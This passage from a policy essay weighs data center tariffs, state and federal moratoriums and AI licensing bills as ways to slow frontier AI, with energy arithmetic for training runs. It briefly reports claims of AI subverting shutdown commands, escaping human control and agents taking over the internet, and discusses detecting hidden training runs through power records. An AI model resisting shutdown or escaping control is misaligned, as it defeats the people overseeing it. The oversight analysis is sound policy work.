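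It is difficult to decide what counts as infrastructure for one project. A substation at the data center's gate clearly counts, but a 765-kilovolt line that a utility needs because ten data centers arrived at once might not. If Nevada treated such a line as part of the wider grid, other customers would share its cost through standard charges. SB Energy's offer at Piketon covers that kind of line, but unlike a 200 MW customer, SB Energy can spread the cost over 10 GW.

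## Proposals to slow AI by limiting data centers and their power

Microsoft's Nevada proposal and the White House pledge both assume that companies will keep building data centers, and address only who pays for the power. State commissions assume the same. None of the tariff rulings in Ohio, Indiana, Georgia or Virginia, and none of FERC's orders on large loads, gives slowing AI as a purpose. The commissions said they were concerned about overestimated demand and dividing costs fairly. Virginia's commission even suggested faster connections for projects that were ready, which would speed up AI if it had any effect.

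### What state lawmakers say they want

Legislatures could cite AI as their reason for restricting data centers, because they don't have to tie restrictions to the cost of service. Their support for data centers has fallen. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that 54 of 473 recent state and federal bills (11%) offered new or larger incentives, down from 32% in his count a year earlier. He links the change to local complaints and a broader backlash against AI.

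The states that came closest to stopping construction gave other reasons, though. Maine's legislature approved a pause on projects above 20 MW so that officials could study the effects on the grid and communities (Governing, *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers*, 2026), but the governor vetoed it. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state with a moratorium, which covers projects that need more than 50 MW and lasts up to a year. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes the moratorium's purpose as studying the effects on the grid, water, air quality and climate goals.

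New York's legislature had already passed its own one-year halt on data center permits in June, along with protections for households (French (2026), in *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). On December 2, a bill with strict data center rules was on its way to Governor Hochul, and lawmakers said her pause was too weak (Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

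The GRID Act is the cost rule in Congress most likely to slow data center construction. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2026 to keep data centers from raising electricity bills. It would require data centers to use their own power sources, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). In Liu and Mays's model, a similar rule reduced data center connections only when turbines were very scarce and prices were capped. Hawley also called for a data center moratorium in November, after heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections.

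### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez say they want to slow AI. Their *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the Senate on March 25, would halt the construction of AI data centers nationwide. Sanders's office said in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the bill would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up". The bill's findings quote technology executives and scientists on lost jobs, surveillance and human extinction. Only one finding mentions electricity, and it concerns the huge campus that Meta is building in Louisiana.

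The bill covers any site, regardless of size, that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers any site above 20 MW that can deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack or that uses liquid cooling. Modern AI chips usually need dense racks and liquid cooling, so this second test would cover most AI sites, however their owners described them. It would probably also cover some scientific supercomputers.

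Companies could not start or continue building data centers, or upgrade existing ones, until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release and spread the gains from AI to workers. New data centers would need the consent of nearby communities and could not raise consumers' electricity bills. A large-load tariff would only partly meet that last condition, because it does little about wholesale prices.

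The bill has made little progress. Sanders's version went to the Senate commerce committee, and the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). In July a House committee prepared to vote on data center energy bills without considering a moratorium (Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). The midterms improved the bill's prospects somewhat, because Democrats won both chambers. On November 17 a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass it, and Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that Representative Chellie Pingree argued for it mostly because of energy costs and pollution. Unless Congress passes the bill by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce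 it, and President Trump could still veto it.

### Proposals that regulate the models

On September 23, 2026, Sanders unveiled a second bill, with Representative Greg Casar, that would pause AI development directly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules and a review process. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors' summary doesn't mention data centers or electricity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress.

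The bill would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' announcement gives that objection some support, because it says both that the ban covers systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged cases of their AI escaping human control (Bernie Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

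Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI but not pause it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and for outside evaluators to confirm it. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can help build better AI, and general pacing of the most capable models. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

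None of the five principles concerns data centers or power. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei considered limiting the computing used for research on new capabilities in September, but now prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. His reason is that blocking models this way rewards making them safer. It also suits a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to future spending. The government could block a training run as well as a release, which Parekh compares to a license to train.

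Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, though its CEO, Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. It also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)).

Researchers who write about slowing AI have likewise focused more on computing than on electricity rates. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats compute as a point of leverage because frontier AI needs so much of it and gets it from a narrow supply chain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that the government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference, or running finished models for users. The data centers would stay open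 under that plan.

### Why power might work as a brake anyway

Regulators can find a large AI site through satellite images and permits, but they would learn about a training run only from the developer, an employee or an evaluator inside the company. A developer also can't replace a site that has lost its power supply as quickly as it can change its plans for a model.

States can limit data centers without Congress, as Governor Kathy Hochul did with her executive order in New York and Governor Greg Abbott did with his pause in Texas. Parekh notes that candidates for governor who promised tougher data center rules won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In Texas and Ohio the governor appoints the utility commissioners, so the elections could also affect tariffs. Industry advocates worried that Democrats elsewhere would copy New York's pause (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call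 it panic’*).

Higher costs would stop the weakest projects first, so a large enough charge could slow the buildout at fairly low economic cost. But present charges are far too small to stop a project that has a tenant, and no commission could justify raising them that much.

A state that wanted to slow frontier AI would get far more from a moratorium than from stricter collateral. By the earlier estimates of what a month is worth, a one-year moratorium would cost a 1,000 MW site about $1.7 billion if its margins were thin and about $9.5 billion if it sold computing at $2,100 per megawatt-hour. The delay would therefore cost the most profitable sites more than the weak ones, and the higher figure is about six times the cost of Dominion's terms.

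### What a limit on sites would miss

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing scale adds about a year to the time needed to build it, which could delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. This supports the idea that slower construction slows AI. But the estimate applies to a company's total computing, and Epoch AI adds that the largest training runs might keep growing fivefold a year by taking a bigger share of it. A utility's meter would not show that shift, because it measures how much power a site uses but not whether the chips are training a model or answering users.

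If a developer's largest training run uses 5% of its computing and a moratorium freezes the total, its largest runs could still grow fivefold a year for almost two years before they used everything, since $5^{1.86} \approx 20$. Supporters can fairly answer that the developer would have to take that computing from paying customers and its own experiments, so the freeze would hurt well before then. How much depends on how badly the company needs the revenue.

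AI can also progress without bigger data centers, because developers can improve the software around an existing model or find more efficient training methods. The Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A freeze would limit this help somewhat, since AI that does research also runs on chips, but researchers could still use their existing chips more efficiently.

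Refusing new power requests would also be too slow to address near-term risks. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of misbehaving AI agents could take over much of the internet. A data center joining AEP Ohio's ordinary queue today would get power in 2031, so refusing its request would have no effect on the models of 2027. The federal bill would act sooner because it would stop sites already under construction, including some due to open within months.

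A pause also applies only in the state that adopts it. New York had more than 12 GW of large projects waiting for connections, according to Data Center Watch. If developers there were as likely to sign contracts as those in AEP Ohio's queue, about 2.3 GW would be under contract, less than a quarter of what SB Energy plans for Piketon. The companies behind those projects could go to Ohio or Texas. A developer that builds its own plant to escape a tariff still needs permits, so a state can regulate it through siting law, but another state might approve the same plant.

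The federal bill would do more to keep companies from avoiding the limits by moving. It would apply in every state and to sites with on-site generation. It would also ban exports of chips for AI use to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries would qualify at first, because their laws would have to cover matters from product approval to union jobs. Companies could still use overseas sites that already have chips, and developers in countries that make their own chips could continue. Allies would have strong reasons to object to the ban.

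The last disagreement is over which companies would gain. Collateral requirements already favor the largest cloud firms over leasing developers and Oracle. A moratorium on new sites would protect companies that already have sites, although the federal bill's ban on upgrades would narrow that advantage. Supporters could fairly argue that a few large companies are easier to supervise than many small ones, but having fewer competitors doesn't make the leading companies train models more slowly, and it leaves more power with the companies the moratorium's sponsors distrust most.

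### Cost rules, moratoriums, compute thresholds and licenses

Rules on models can aim more precisely. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Amodei wants strengthened, imposes safety disclosure duties on developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. A compute threshold like this could also trigger a ban or a waiting period. The energy a run needs is roughly

$$E = \frac{O\,w}{r}$$

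where $O$ is the number of operations, $w$ is the power that each chip draws with its share of cooling, and $r$ is the useful operations it performs per second. With 2 kilowatts and $10^{15}$ operations per second, which is plausible for a recent Nvidia chip, a run of $10^{26}$ operations takes about 56 gigawatt-hours.

| Size of run | Time at a 20 MW site | Time at a 1,000 MW site |
|---|---|---|
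| $10^{26}$ operations | 116 days | 2.3 days |
| $10^{27}$ operations | 3.2 years | 23 days |

New York's 50 MW cutoff would allow a new site where a training run could pass California's threshold in about seven weeks. A larger run needs a large site or several linked ones, so a limit on power can partly constrain frontier training. But the limit applies equally to a site of the same size that never trains a model.

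| Tool | How precisely it hits frontier training | How developers could avoid it | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-load tariff | Poorly, since it covers any large customer or data center | On-site generation, or a utility with easier terms | State commissions, with FERC for transmission |
| Moratorium on sites | Poorly to moderately, since it also stops sites that only serve users | Another state, or more training at existing sites | Governors and legislatures locally, Congress nationally |
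| Compute threshold | Well for large runs, badly for capable models trained cheaply | More efficient training, or false reporting | Congress, and states unless federal law overrides them |
| License based on capability | Best in principle, if tests detect the dangerous abilities | Training abroad, or abilities that tests miss | Congress, through an agency with technical staff |

The tools states can use today are the least precise. A licensing system would require legislation from Congress and a capable agency, and Cappelletti reported in September that Trump was resisting calls for more oversight. States could pass their own rules on models, but the administration has tried to curtail such laws. Parekh reports that Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas.

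Power records could still help enforce rules on models. A hidden training run of $10^{27}$ operations would need about 560 gigawatt-hours, so an inspector who knew how much electricity a developer's sites used, and how much of it went to serving customers, could calculate the maximum amount of undisclosed training. Utilities already know the total for each site on their grids, but the amount used to serve customers would have to come from the developer or from evaluators inside the company.
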